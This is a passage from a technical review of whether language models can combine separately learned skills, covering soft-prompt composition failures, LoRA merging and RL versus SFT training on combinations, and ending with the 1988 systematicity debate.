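| Records, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

These are averages over 27 ordered pairs of digit skills and 20 or 30 pairs of record edits, with three training runs each. The 88.2% is low because the 7B model failed to learn one skill in one run. Without that run, the average is 98.1%.

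The limits of a single pass can't fully explain the failures, even though two calls give the model more computation and a written intermediate result. Abbreviating someone's first name doesn't depend on doubling the total, so a model could make both edits in parallel. Yet the 7B model's accuracy on such pairs was 98 points lower in one call than in two. With written instructions and worked examples instead of soft prompts, the same model got 91.7% of these pairs right in one call, up from 1.2%. Written instructions helped much less when both edits changed the total and their order mattered.

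### Partners that work

The digit skills do combine with some other operations. When paired in one call with one of the six older operations from their training, their median accuracy was 100% in both orders on all four models. The weakest results came from the 1.5B model, where 26 of 108 combinations scored below 90% when the older operation came first.

Unlike the new skills, the older operations were learned in the model's own weights and had appeared in the new skills' training. To hold the function constant, the researchers trained a soft prompt to reverse strings, which the 1.5B model could already do. The soft prompt reversed strings of the usual length correctly every time. It also worked with each of the seven older operations at least 98% of the time, including adding 1 to each digit, which had been left out of its training.

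When combined with the other soft prompts, however, the learned reversal behaved very differently from the old reversal label. The researchers measured how often the first skill's effect was visible in the output, whether or not the model had applied the second skill. With the old label in second place, the effect was visible in at least 96.9% of outputs for each of the 18 blocks tested. With the learned reversal in second place, it was visible in less than 20% of outputs for 16 of the 18. Both versions of "reverse" compute the same function, so the function itself can't be causing the conflict. The cause could be that the second block consists of learned vectors, or that the two blocks never appeared together in training.

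### Position, size and identity

Adding a second block changes the prompt in several ways, including putting more distance between the first block and the digits. To test distance alone, the researchers raised the position numbers of everything after the first block by 20 without inserting anything. This reduced the skill's visible effect to below 20% for 63 of 66 blocks, all of which had scored at least 80% without the gap. Inserting 20 random vectors did the same to 55 of them. A skill can therefore fail with no second skill present. The empty gap is artificial, though, because in an ordinary combination the second block fills those positions.

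The researchers then retrained the digit skills with random vectors or neutral text inserted into half of the training prompts. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, all 18 retrained blocks tolerated 20 random vectors, and each scored 100% alone, but their median accuracy in combination was 0.3%. A learned second block suppressed the first in 73 of 81 cases, compared with 74 before retraining. Sensitivity to layout was therefore a weakness, but it did not cause these skills to fail in combination.

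Learned vectors are also about six times as long as the random ones in that test, so their length alone might explain why the second block disrupts the first. The next test therefore used random blocks with the same number of vectors as the learned second block, matched in length one by one. On the two smaller Qwen models, the first skill survived the random block but not the learned one in 25 and 23 of the 27 pairs. This happened in only 9 pairs on Gemma and 12 on the 7B model, mostly because the random block was itself harmful there. Vector length therefore doesn't explain the failure on the two smaller Qwen models, and the test is inconclusive for the other two models.

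In the last test, the researchers retrained each skill alongside the frozen blocks of some of the other skills, leaving the rest out. They then replaced those partner blocks with new ones trained separately on the same operations. Every block scored at least 90% alone. The table shows median accuracy in combination.

| Partner in the test | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| The same block as in training | 98.0% | 95.3% |
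| A new block for the same operation | 12.7% | 0.5% |
| A block for an operation left out of training | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The old and new partner blocks started from identical vectors and were trained with the same procedure, differing only in the sample of training examples. The researchers added this test after seeing their earlier results, and it covers two models from one family, but the drop is too large to depend on the exact choice of threshold or average.

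The skill had apparently learned to work with a particular set of vectors rather than with "swap" as an operation, since otherwise any competent swap block should have worked. This also explains why a good score on a single task is such weak evidence that a block will combine with others. Training on single tasks and familiar partners determines what the model does when it reads a block in those prompts. Many different sets of vectors can produce that behaviour, and they can have quite different effects in a prompt that training never included. Of the 72 digit blocks in the study, 70 would have qualified for a library of reusable skills if each had been tested only on its own, yet all 27 pairs interfered on every model.

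### What repair costs

Training one of the two blocks in a failing pair further on eight examples of the combination raised median accuracy on the pair from almost zero to between 4 and 52%, depending on the model and the training run. This training also largely erased the block's original skill, and median accuracy on that skill alone fell to between 1 and 23%.

Rehearsing the original task on the same inputs prevented most of this damage and kept the skill at 89% or above. Rehearsal doubles the number of training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much it would help if the total stayed the same. With enough examples, a model can learn to combine two skills with little harm to either. At 1,024 examples of the combination, 26 of 27 pairs on each of the three smaller digit models reached 95%, and neither skill lost more than 5 points.

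But a repaired skill can still get worse when it is combined with another label. After a repair with rehearsal, the first skill of a pair lost a median of 9 to 32 points when the label for "do nothing" followed it, even though it still worked alone.

Repairs also failed to carry over to new combinations. On one set of skills for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the researchers repaired each second skill on combinations with three or four first skills, then tested it after a first skill that the repair had left out. Accuracy was 90.4% on the trained combinations and 10.4% on the held-out ones, compared with 5.7% without repair. Only 4 of the 27 held-out pairs improved by 10 points or more. A single connecting block shared by 18 pairs did no better. Three or four first skills may be too few, since the small networks of Wold and colleagues needed a varied mix of verbs before they could use a familiar verb in a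 new position.

### Cases without an explanation

The errors don't point to a common cause. On digits, the model applied only the second skill more often (8.5 to 12.0% of outputs) than only the first (0.8 to 4.6%), but most outputs matched neither. In the record edits, the first edit was visible in 60 to 72% of outputs and the second in only 10 to 30%, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. One possible reason is that the record edits were trained only with a "do nothing" label, which might have taught the model to ignore any other block. Tests that blocked attention between parts of the prompt neither confirmed this nor ruled it out.

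A few pairs worked from the start. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, mirroring each digit (replacing d with 9 − d) and then replacing even digits with 1 and odd ones with 0 had a median accuracy of 97%. After the retraining that made skills more tolerant of insertions, the same pair scored 0%. The researchers could not explain why the even-odd skill tolerated insertions so much better than the others.

They also copied internal vectors from a run in which the first skill worked into a failing run, which raised accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases on the smaller models. But the best place to insert the vectors varied from case to case, and the same method worked in only one of eight cases in a wider search on the 7B model. After the empty gap of 20 positions, the attention heads that read a skill's block still attended to it almost as strongly as before, although the skill's effect had disappeared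 from the output. So the problem was in how the model used the block, and they couldn't find where the information was lost.

### An earlier report of success

Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, reported that soft prompts trained independently can be combined without further training. *When Skills Fail to Compose* uses their recipe to train its digit skills. In their test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, combining the soft prompts for a shift to the right and the even-odd skill clearly outperformed a prompt with up to 100 worked examples of each skill.

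That result is more like the later failures than it seems. Accuracy fell from about 57% on two-digit strings to about 21% on eight-digit strings. These figures pool both orders of the skills, which give the same answer here because moving digits doesn't change which of them are even. When the later study repeated the test and scored the orders separately, the model got 12.5 to 13.6% right with the shift first and 44.0 to 89.8% with the even-odd skill first. Its pooled scores were within the range of the original ones. The combination can work, but its accuracy depends heavily on the order, which the pooled average doesn't show.

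Berthon and colleagues also tested each new skill with older operations left out of its training. Across six such operations, average accuracy on pairs was 85% for the even-odd skill and 72% for the shift. This suggests that a new skill combines more easily with an operation in the model's own weights than with another soft prompt. The success on held-out pairs depended on including combinations in training. When each new skill was trained only by itself, the averages were 36% and 46%.

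Some of that 36% average comes from combinations that don't require the model to combine skills. The older operation "polarity" turns odd digits into 1 and even digits into 0. Applying it before or after the even-odd skill gives the same result as the even-odd skill alone, and so does adding a "do nothing" step. This is composition equivalence in the sense of Pruthi and colleagues. Without practice in combining, the even-odd skill scored 95 and 99% with these two operations, but zero with adding or subtracting 1, which a model can't ignore.

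In a second experiment, which used ordinary language, Llama 3.2 3B had to write a short text containing two kinds of argument, "modus ponens" and "statistical syllogism", after separate training on each with 300 examples. With both soft prompts, it usually included both arguments. The prompt also contained a definition and an example of each, and GPT-5 graded the texts. The task doesn't require applying one skill to the output of the other, so it resembles the record edits with written instructions, which also went well. *When Skills Fail to Compose* did not repeat this experiment and doesn't contradict it.

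### Adding LoRA modules together

LoRA modules, often called adapters, can also hold separately trained skills. If one adapter adds U₁V₁ to a weight matrix W and another adds U₂V₂, the simplest way to merge them is W + U₁V₁ + U₂V₂. Both updates then act on every input, including inputs meant for the other skill. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) found that, in fine-tuned models, an update substantially changes predictions on tasks it wasn't trained for.

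Merging can therefore damage individual skills even on tasks that don't require combining them. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), a simple merge of four adapters for Llama 3.1 8B reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 70.7 to 60.3% and on programming tasks from 62.8 to 44.5%. Including a defective adapter roughly doubled the loss in mathematics, so some earlier estimates of interference may partly reflect defective adapters.

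Better merging methods protect the individual skills. In *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) let a new adapter use the input features of older ones but not alter their outputs. Their method beat the best of fourteen alternatives in 24 of 32 comparisons. These comparisons score each task separately, so a merged model could keep both "passive" and "question" and still be unable to form a passive question.

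To test whether models can combine separately learned facts, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where people live, then asked where someone's spouse lives. The names and places were real but the relationships were invented. With the two adapters combined, six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters got only 1 to 9% right, even though they were prompted to reason in writing.

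Accuracy rose to between 74 and 95% when the training data for both adapters also included worked two-hop examples about other, fictional people. When only one adapter's data included them, accuracy was 9 to 35%. Examples without the written steps barely helped. The worked examples helped even when they used a different pair of relations, so a shared way of laying out the steps seems to matter more than practice on the exact combination.

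The paper also proves, for a simplified network with one layer, that adding two such adapters doesn't produce composition. An update that changes one fact has the form (new − old)kᵀ/|k|², where k is the internal vector for the question about that fact, and "new" and "old" are the outputs for the two answers. For a different question with vector z, the update adds (new − old) multiplied by k·z/|k|² to the output. A two-hop question partly resembles both single questions, so the network outputs a blend of the two stored answers and never uses the first to look up the second. A network with one layer has no later layer in which to do the second lookup, so the proof can't show that deeper networks must fail, and the experiments are better evidence about those networks.

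Other papers report gains from merging on tasks with different requirements. In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar and colleagues (2024) combined an adapter for mathematics with one for programming to solve word problems with code. With suitable weights for each adapter, the merge beat a single adapter trained on the mixed data by 12% on average. Pretraining data contains a lot of mathematics written as code, so the combination was not new to the model. In *LatentSkill* (2026), an agent in a simulated household succeeded in 25 of 31 episodes with two merged skills and in 21 with only one, a difference too small for a firm conclusion. The improvement came from a method that counts the parts common to both skills only once. Simply adding the skills did slightly worse overall than using the single skill.

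### Skills that share weights

The grammar experiment trained all ten transformations together in one adapter, so some of these failures have no direct counterpart there. It produced only one learned version of the passive, so there was no version trained separately from the rest of the model to swap in. Its labels were ordinary text, which a model can process in many positions, whereas a soft prompt may stop working when its position changes. The results on replacement and layout are therefore weak evidence of how jointly trained skills will behave.

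Joint training can turn out differently, as it did with the digit models. Berthon and colleagues trained the seven older operations together in one LoRA adapter, with all of the pairs and three quarters of the triples. On eight-digit strings, the model answered 74% of the held-out triples correctly in a direct answer, compared with 79% of the trained ones. This test is easier than it looks, because three in seven of the possible triples include the "do nothing" operation and so reduce to a pair from the training data. Even so, the gap between trained and held-out triples is much smaller than the gap between one call and two for the soft prompts.

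The damage from repair is more likely to carry over to skills that share the same weights, because further training on a combination can overwrite a skill there too. Joint training can include examples of the single skills throughout, much like the rehearsal that protected the soft prompts. In one set of soft prompts, practice on some combinations didn't transfer to new partners, but that doesn't establish whether it would with shared weights.

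## Imitation, reward and training on combinations

Almost all the training described so far works by imitation (SFT), including the grammar experiment in which Llama failed on most held-out pairs. Several studies report that RL, which rewards a model's own correct answers, teaches models to combine skills where SFT fails. These comparisons often change both the training method and whether the training problems contain combinations. If a model trained with RL on pairs of operations beats one that imitated single operations, the practice on pairs alone might explain the difference.

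### Functions with meaningless names

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, varied both the training method (imitation or reward) and whether the training included combinations, from the same starting point. They wrote 25 Python functions that change strings. For example, one puts quotation marks around every character and another collapses runs of the same letter. The functions have names such as "func_16" that don't describe what they do.

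Llama 3.1 8B first learned the functions one at a time. With the definitions in the prompt, it reasoned in writing about what a function would return. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the resulting examples, so it had to remember what each function name meant. This is rejection fine-tuning, a form of SFT in which a model imitates its own correct answers.

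For the second stage, the researchers divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on one group and tested it on the other. No function in the test had appeared in any combination during fine-tuning, so the test was harder than one that leaves out only particular pairs. The model still reasoned in writing without seeing the definitions. One version continued with rejection fine-tuning, now on pairs. Others used GRPO, a common RL method that makes a model's above-average answers to a prompt more likely and its below-average ones less likely. The reward depended only on the final string.

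| Second stage | New pairs | New chains of three |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Neither the reward nor the pairs were enough on their own. With both, the model also reached about 15% on chains of four, twice as long as any chain in its RL training.

These scores could still be much higher. In the RL runs, accuracy on single functions was roughly 75 to 90%, so the product baseline is 56 to 81% for pairs and 42 to 73% for chains of three. The 64% on pairs is within the baseline range, but the 27% on chains of three is well below it.

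Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the answers on chains of three by type of error. After RL on single functions or rejection fine-tuning on pairs, more than half of the answers ignored the composition, for example by analysing only one function, and over 35% misread its structure. After RL on pairs, no answer ignored the composition. The model got 28.1% right, and most failures (55%) came from misapplying a single function. This implies that each step succeeded about 70 to 75% of the time, depending on whether the 55% is a share of all answers or only of the wrong ones. Either rate is no better than the worst accuracy on single functions. The later steps may be harder because they start from strings that other functions have already changed. For example, putting quotation marks around every character triples a string's length.

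It is less clear that RL taught the model something new. Nested function calls are common in code, so Llama had certainly read many. The first stage then trained it only on single calls, which may have given it a habit of treating every problem as a single call, and RL on pairs may mainly have broken that habit. Yuan and colleagues argue that RL taught a new skill, because its advantage grew with the number of attempts. On chains of five, the RL model led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points when each had 1,024 attempts and needed only one success. If RL had only made existing solutions more likely, the starting model should have caught up. But a strong enough habit could also keep the starting model from succeeding, even in 1,024 attempts. Testing the original Llama on nested calls, with the definitions in the prompt, would help distinguish the two explanations.

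Some of the benefit carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown by rejection fine-tuning solved about 17% of the puzzles with three numbers. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included pairs of them raised it to 35%, although no RL problem involved Countdown. A model without the Countdown basics failed completely. Countdown is largely a search for the right expression, so the benefit may have come from a general tendency to work through several steps.

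### Rewarding single functions or whole chains

In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the method fixed and changed the problems. They used the same kind of Llama model and 24 of the same functions, but added ten "routing mechanisms", which determine whether a function receives the previous result, an earlier one or several results joined together.

All their models started with SFT on correct worked answers to chains of three. One then received 300 steps of RL on single functions, and another received 300 steps of RL on chains of three. On unseen chains of four, the SFT model scored 4.8%, the model with RL on single functions 14.8%, and the model with RL on chains 42.6%. Both RL models earned rewards in the same way, so the 28-point difference between them comes from the problems they trained on. More practice with the individual functions probably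 doesn't explain the difference, because the model with RL on chains only matched the other RL model when tested on single functions.

However, all three models had already imitated chains, so the 14.8% doesn't show what RL on single functions does for a model that has never seen a combination. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, such a model scored close to zero on chains of three.

Another experiment compares trained and unseen combinations directly. SFT included all the functions in one version and left out four in the other, although RL still included every function.

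| Training | Trained pairs | Unseen pairs | Trained chains of three | Unseen chains of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all functions | 91% | 30% | 83% | 22% |
| The same, then RL | 99% | 67% | 98% | 55% |
| SFT without four functions | 90% | 24% | 84% | 15% |
| The same, then RL | 99% | 52% | 96% | 36% |

RL roughly halved the gap between trained and unseen pairs, from 61 to 32 points. It did not make up for functions missing from SFT. Leaving them out hardly affected the trained combinations but lowered post-RL scores on unseen chains of three by 19 points.

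The Llama model's 30% on unseen pairs seems to conflict with the results of Pruthi and colleagues, whose step-by-step models also learned by imitation but got nearly all held-out chains right. Those models copied a fixed layout that listed each intermediate result, and they had only six functions to combine. The Llama model imitated free-form reasoning about 24 functions and ten ways of connecting them. Imitation can therefore teach a model to combine operations, at least when the worked answers separate the steps clearly and training covers the possible pairings well.

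To find out what RL needs to include, Kong and colleagues removed eight functions from the RL problems, along with every chain that contained them. Accuracy on chains with these functions fell. Putting the functions back as single problems recovered part of the loss but helped little on longer chains. Putting them back inside chains recovered much more. Adding the single problems to the SFT data instead made almost no difference. Withholding one of the routing mechanisms produced a similar pattern, except that short chains restored accuracy better than long ones.

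Kong and colleagues also varied how much the combinations in SFT and RL overlapped. Performance on trained combinations hardly changed. On unseen ones, models did best when SFT and RL shared no combinations and worst when SFT included all the combinations used in RL. They conclude that SFT should cover all the functions and RL should concentrate on new combinations of them. But two sets with no overlap contain more distinct combinations in total than two overlapping sets of the same size. Some of the benefit may come from this variety, which also helped the small networks of Wold and colleagues without any RL.

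### How a reward can separate operations

Imitation does not require a model to separate operations that always occur together. In the *Mirage* experiment where "rotate" always followed "shift", a model could ignore the label after "shift" and still reproduce every training example.

In RL, the same model would produce several answers to a prompt that asks for two shifts. Most might end with "rotate", but if a few repeated the shift, only those would earn a reward. Training would then teach the model to follow the second label. This requires a prompt with the new combination and a way to check the answer, but no worked solution.

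Kong and colleagues give a formal version of this argument. Suppose that the demonstrations for a prompt show only some of its valid solutions, which make up a share s of the total when each solution is weighted by its probability. The demonstrations then look the same whether or not the remaining solutions exist. The differences in probability between these two cases, added up over all solutions, come to 2(1 − s). If s is 0.6, the total is 0.8 out of a possible 2, and this difference cannot be learned from further imitation of the same kind. The proof fits their experiments only loosely, because a chain of string functions has just one correct series of intermediate results, so its valid solutions differ mainly in how the model words the reasoning.

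Their guarantee for new combinations also holds only if training included every local connection that the new combination needs, a condition much like coverage. A chain of three transformations built from two familiar pairs can meet this condition, but a held-out pair may not.

The effect of the reward is easier to quantify. Let p be the probability that an attempt includes some useful step, such as repeating the shift, and let Δ be the chance of success with that step minus the chance without it. Among successful attempts, the step is more common than p by

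p(1 − p)Δ / P(success).

Suppose the model tries the step in 10% of its attempts, and succeeds half the time with it and 10% of the time without it. Its success rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14. The increase in the step's frequency is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.14 = 0.257, so the step appears in 35.7% of successful attempts. If the step makes no difference to success, Δ is 0 and the step's frequency doesn't change.

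If p is 0, the increase is also 0, however useful the step would be. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) describe a case close to this in *Select and Improve*. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic with 11 relabelled numbers. Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations, and others give the result and ask for the starting number. The worked answers could go forwards, from the first operation to the last, or backwards from the end.

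After RL, a model that had imitated only backward solutions improved from 38.9% to 96.0% at finding the starting number in long problems. Its accuracy at calculating the result, where working forwards is the natural method, stayed at about 12%, not far above the 9% expected from guessing among 11 numbers. When SFT included both methods, chosen at random for each problem, the model learned during RL to match the method to the problem and scored over 94% on both types. RL could reinforce a method the model already used, but it didn't lead the model to a method that was missing from its attempts.

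The enrichment formula does not explain why RL beat rejection fine-tuning, because it describes the effect of keeping successful attempts, and rejection fine-tuning keeps them too. In the example, a model that perfectly imitated its successful attempts would use the step 35.7% of the time after one round, 73.5% after two and 93.3% after three. But in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the model improved little after the first of six rounds.

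Unlike rejection fine-tuning, GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose a model skips a step and happens to reach the right string. Rejection fine-tuning adds this answer to its training examples. GRPO rewards it too, but makes the same shortcut less likely whenever it leads to a wrong answer elsewhere.

This would fit the findings of Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a transformer from scratch on chains of symbol-rewriting rules, so they could check every step it wrote. After reinforcement learning (RL) that rewarded only correct final answers, the model solved new problems that the earlier model had rarely solved, even with far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped at first and then stalled. It produced many invalid shortcuts, whereas RL concentrated on valid steps that the model could reuse.

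### Does the model need earlier practice in combining?

Abdulsalam and colleagues say that RL gave their model new strategies. The model first became more reliable at the basic rules and then began to merge them, by collapsing several successive rewrites into one step or carrying out independent rewrites at the same time. They found a related effect when Qwen3 4B simplified logical circuits. Within 16 attempts after RL, Qwen3 4B found valid compressed solutions that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. Some of the merged steps also worked with new variables and with a type of problem that training had never required.

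Krishnamurthy and colleagues are more sceptical, concluding that RL can extend a model's ability to combine skills but doesn't create it from scratch. In a second experiment, they linked arithmetic problems so that the answer to one part became a number in the next. They included two-part problems in one model's SFT data and only separate problems in another's, then gave both models RL on problems with three to five parts. The first model improved substantially, but the second didn't improve at all, although it had learned the individual skills. They acknowledge the tension between their findings and the string-function results.

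Results are also discouraging when models are rewarded only for separate skills. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B with RL on pairs of mathematical skills, never combining the two in one problem. The model often improved a lot on the individual skills. On problems that needed both, most gains were about 6 points or less, and the model did not improve on problems combining greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. The two most successful pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing one skill in these pairs with a similar one reduced the gain substantially, and replacing both often removed it.

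Results on these mathematics problems are harder to interpret than results on chains of functions. Sun and colleagues chose combinations that a model can't solve by applying one skill after the other. For example, training covers the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the roots of a polynomial, while the test asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. This also requires working out how the idea of a common divisor applies to polynomials, and a model may fail because it can't do that. Some of the separate skills also remained weak, with one pattern-matching skill rising only from 6% to 22%.

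*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems by using operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one. A problem with one operation might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined problem might add two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

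RL on single operations barely improved performance on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. RL on sequences improved it considerably and left the model about as good at single operations as training on them directly did. Three models from different families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. The difference was largest on a task that required working out several branches and merging their results. On larger problems of this kind, RL on single operations left accuracy near zero.

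Differences in the starting models and problems resolve much of the apparent disagreement.

| Task | Model | Combinations before RL | RL problems | Effect on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String functions | Llama 3.1 8B | None in fine-tuning | Single functions | Little or none |
| String functions | Llama 3.1 8B | None in fine-tuning | Pairs | Large gain |
| Mathematical skills | Qwen2.5 7B | None in the experiment | Separate skills | Mostly little or none |
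| Data structures | Three models, 4 to 8B | None in the experiment | Single operations | Little gain |
| Data structures | Three models, 4 to 8B | None in the experiment | Sequences | Large gain |
| Linked arithmetic | Qwen2.5 1.5B | None in fine-tuning | Three to five parts | No gain |
| Linked arithmetic | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Two-part problems | Three to five parts | Large gain |
| Symbol rewriting | Small transformer | Chains of rewrites | New rewriting problems | New merged steps |

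Rewarding a model for using skills one at a time rarely teaches it to combine them, as Yuan and colleagues also found. Abdulsalam and colleagues' finding is also compatible with the sceptical view, because their model had learned chains of rewrites before RL began. Its success depended on how that earlier training organised the basic rules. The model developed steps that were new to it by building on procedures it could already carry out.

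The results on the string functions and the linked arithmetic problems still conflict. Neither model had combined its new skills during SFT, and both then received rewards for combinations, but only Llama, the string-function model, improved. Several differences could explain this. Llama is about five times as large and knew nested function calls from pretraining. It also started with pairs, which it sometimes solved, whereas the arithmetic model had to start with three to five parts.

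Lucky guesses may have made the arithmetic harder to learn. With 11 possible answers, a model that ignores the links between the parts will still be right about one time in eleven, so some rewards go to bad methods. In the string task, a bad method almost never produces the right answer by luck. Training the arithmetic model with RL on two-part problems, with none in its SFT data, would show whether it needed to imitate combinations or only needed an easier start. The string-function result already shows that imitating combinations during fine-tuning isn't always necessary.

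He and colleagues also explain mathematically why practice on single operations can fail to transfer. They prove that a model's failure rate on a chain is at most C × ε, where ε is its error rate on single operations and C depends on how well the single problems cover the situations that arise in the chain. For each situation, they divide the number of times it is expected to occur in a correctly solved chain by its share of the single problems. C is the largest of these ratios.

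Suppose ε is 1% and chains have ten steps. If situations are equally common in single problems and in chains, C is 10 and the model fails on at most 10% of chains. But suppose one situation, such as inserting an item into a list that has just lost one, makes up 20% of the steps in chains and only 2% of the single problems. It then occurs twice per chain on average, so C is at least 2 / 0.02 = 100 and the limit on the failure rate is 100% or higher. The model may still do well on chains, but its low error rate on single problems doesn't guarantee it.

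Transfer from chains to single problems is easier than the reverse. If a mistake in the first step always spoils the final answer, a model that solves 95% of chains must get at least 95% of first steps right. It will therefore do well on single problems that resemble the beginnings of chains.

The same study compares imitation (SFT) with reward (RL) on training data that contains combinations. For SFT, a program wrote fixed step-by-step solutions. The model trained on these clean examples did well on sequences of the trained lengths but much worse on longer ones, where the RL model did better.

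### Making the first correct answers possible

When a model never solves a combined problem, researchers can build a solution from parts it gets right. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model answer each part separately, then join the answers with a fixed rule and fine-tune the model on the result. They then repeat this with longer problems. The method does not require anyone to supply correct answers to the longer problems, but someone must specify how to divide the problems and join the answers.

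Training on combinations worked well for pipelines, which are short programs in which each command processes text and passes its output to the next. Qwen3.5 2B learned 119 commands separately, and the researchers joined these into pipelines. Training on pipelines of up to four commands also improved accuracy on pipelines of five and six. Training on the model's own direct attempts at whole pipelines helped little. Both methods use imitation, so the difference came from the quality of the combined examples.

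Shin and colleagues identify three ways the method can fail. The first is that the model may be unreliable on the individual parts of a task. In a task about finding routes through connected rooms, a model that initially solved 99.4% of single rooms averaged 80.9% on routes through 2 to 13 rooms. A model that initially solved 79.9% of single rooms averaged only 19.4%, because an error in one room makes the whole route wrong.

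The joining rule can also give a wrong answer when every part is right. To add 1160 and 2245, the researchers' rule splits the numbers into blocks and adds 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105. Writing them side by side gives 33105 instead of 3405, because the rule ignores the carry. Training on unfiltered examples improved the model at first and then made it worse. When the researchers removed examples with this error, the model kept improving and even solved sums that needed a carry between blocks.

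Filtering out mistakes can't help when the correct examples leave out a kind of case. In a task about the longest run of a repeated symbol, the rule takes the longer of the runs in two strings, so it misses a run that crosses the join. For 01111 followed by 11200, the rule gives four, but the correct length is six. Removing these mistakes leaves no examples where the joined string has a longer run than either original string. The model's accuracy fell almost to zero when the run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in the original strings.

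This problem was milder with the text-processing commands. The model scored 88% on pipelines whose commands had all appeared in training pipelines, 73% when one command had appeared only on its own, and 46% when every command had appeared only on its own. It could therefore still combine many commands that it had only practised separately. The task is easier in one way than predicting strings, because the model only writes the commands and the computer works out the intermediate results.

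The composed labels don't have to be perfect. Shin and colleagues prove that the labels' error rate is at most the rate of errors in the parts plus the rate of errors from the joining rule. If this sum is below the model's error rate when it answers whole problems directly, the composed labels are more accurate than its direct answers. On questions that need several facts from a set of passages, only 45% of the smallest model's first composed labels were correct, but training on them still improved its direct answers.

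They also used composed labels to prepare models for RL. A six-layer transformer learned chains of one or two of the string functions from Yuan and colleagues, then had to solve chains of five. With RL alone, it never produced a correct answer and so never received a reward. This is the p = 0 case of the enrichment formula, and doubling the number of attempts made no difference. After brief SFT on composed labels, its accuracy rose steadily during RL, even though the whole procedure used half as many tokens. Only 77% of the labels were correct, about what one would expect from five steps that are each right 95% of the time.

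When the model can already find some correct answers, the warm-up mostly saves tokens. On Python programs made of three functions, Qwen3.5 2B reached 54.3% with RL alone and 55.6% with a warm-up and a limit of half as many tokens. *Composition-RL* (2026), by Xu, Bai and colleagues, joins existing mathematics problems into harder ones whose answers a program can still check. It uses these problems directly in RL, so the model has to solve at least some of them without a worked example.

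## What the results say about systematicity

Most of the models that handled held-out combinations had first practised other combinations. Whether this counts as systematicity depends on what systematicity requires. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that people can handle related combinations because of the mind's design. They were arguing against connectionism, which explains thinking by networks of simple units that learn by changing the strength of their connections. They defended the rival "Classical" view that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, much as in a computer program.

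### The argument of 1988

Fodor and Pylyshyn start from the premise that language is systematic. Any native speaker of English who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. A traveller who had learned only part of a phrase book might be able to say just one of these. Their claim is about syntax, because vocabulary can be learned piecemeal (knowing "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer"). They extend the claim to thought, since anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think the reverse. They also extend it to animals, and expect that few could learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle but be unable to learn the opposite choice.

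The second premise is that this pattern needs an explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn call a mind made up of unrelated abilities "punctate". They say that such minds don't occur, and they don't believe this is an accident. A theory of the mind should therefore rule out punctate minds, as well as being compatible with the minds that exist.

The third premise is that structured representations would explain systematicity. Suppose "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and English has a rule that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence. A speaker who knows the rule can then produce and understand both sentences, because either noun phrase can come first. The same holds for thoughts if they are made of parts, as long as each part contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it appears. The parts of the idiom "kick the bucket" don't do this, so knowing what the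 words mean is little help in understanding the whole.

The fourth premise is that networks without such structure do not guarantee systematicity. A person who can infer P from "P and Q" can also infer it from "P and Q and R". A simple network might have a separate unit for each of these statements, with connections from both to the unit for P. But because the units have no parts in common, the network could equally well have only one of those connections, and so be able to make one inference but not the other.

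Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that connectionists can't explain systematicity just by choosing to build networks without gaps. They say a theory has to specify a mechanism that enforces systematicity, and the only one they know of is Classical architecture. They accept that a network could implement this architecture, as a computer's circuits do, but argue that the symbols would then explain the systematicity and the network would only be the hardware.

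By this standard, a model that can apply A after B and B after C, but not A after C, has the kind of gap that minds are supposed not to have.

### Connectionist replies

*Systematicity redux*, a later philosophical paper, describes the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematic thought, it isn't an adequate theory of the mind. If it explains systematic thought by implementing a system of structured symbols, it isn't an alternative to the Classical view.

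Lake and Baroni (2023) describe two main kinds of reply to the argument in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. Some critics deny that people are as systematic as the argument assumes, and others look for networks more systematic than the simplest ones.

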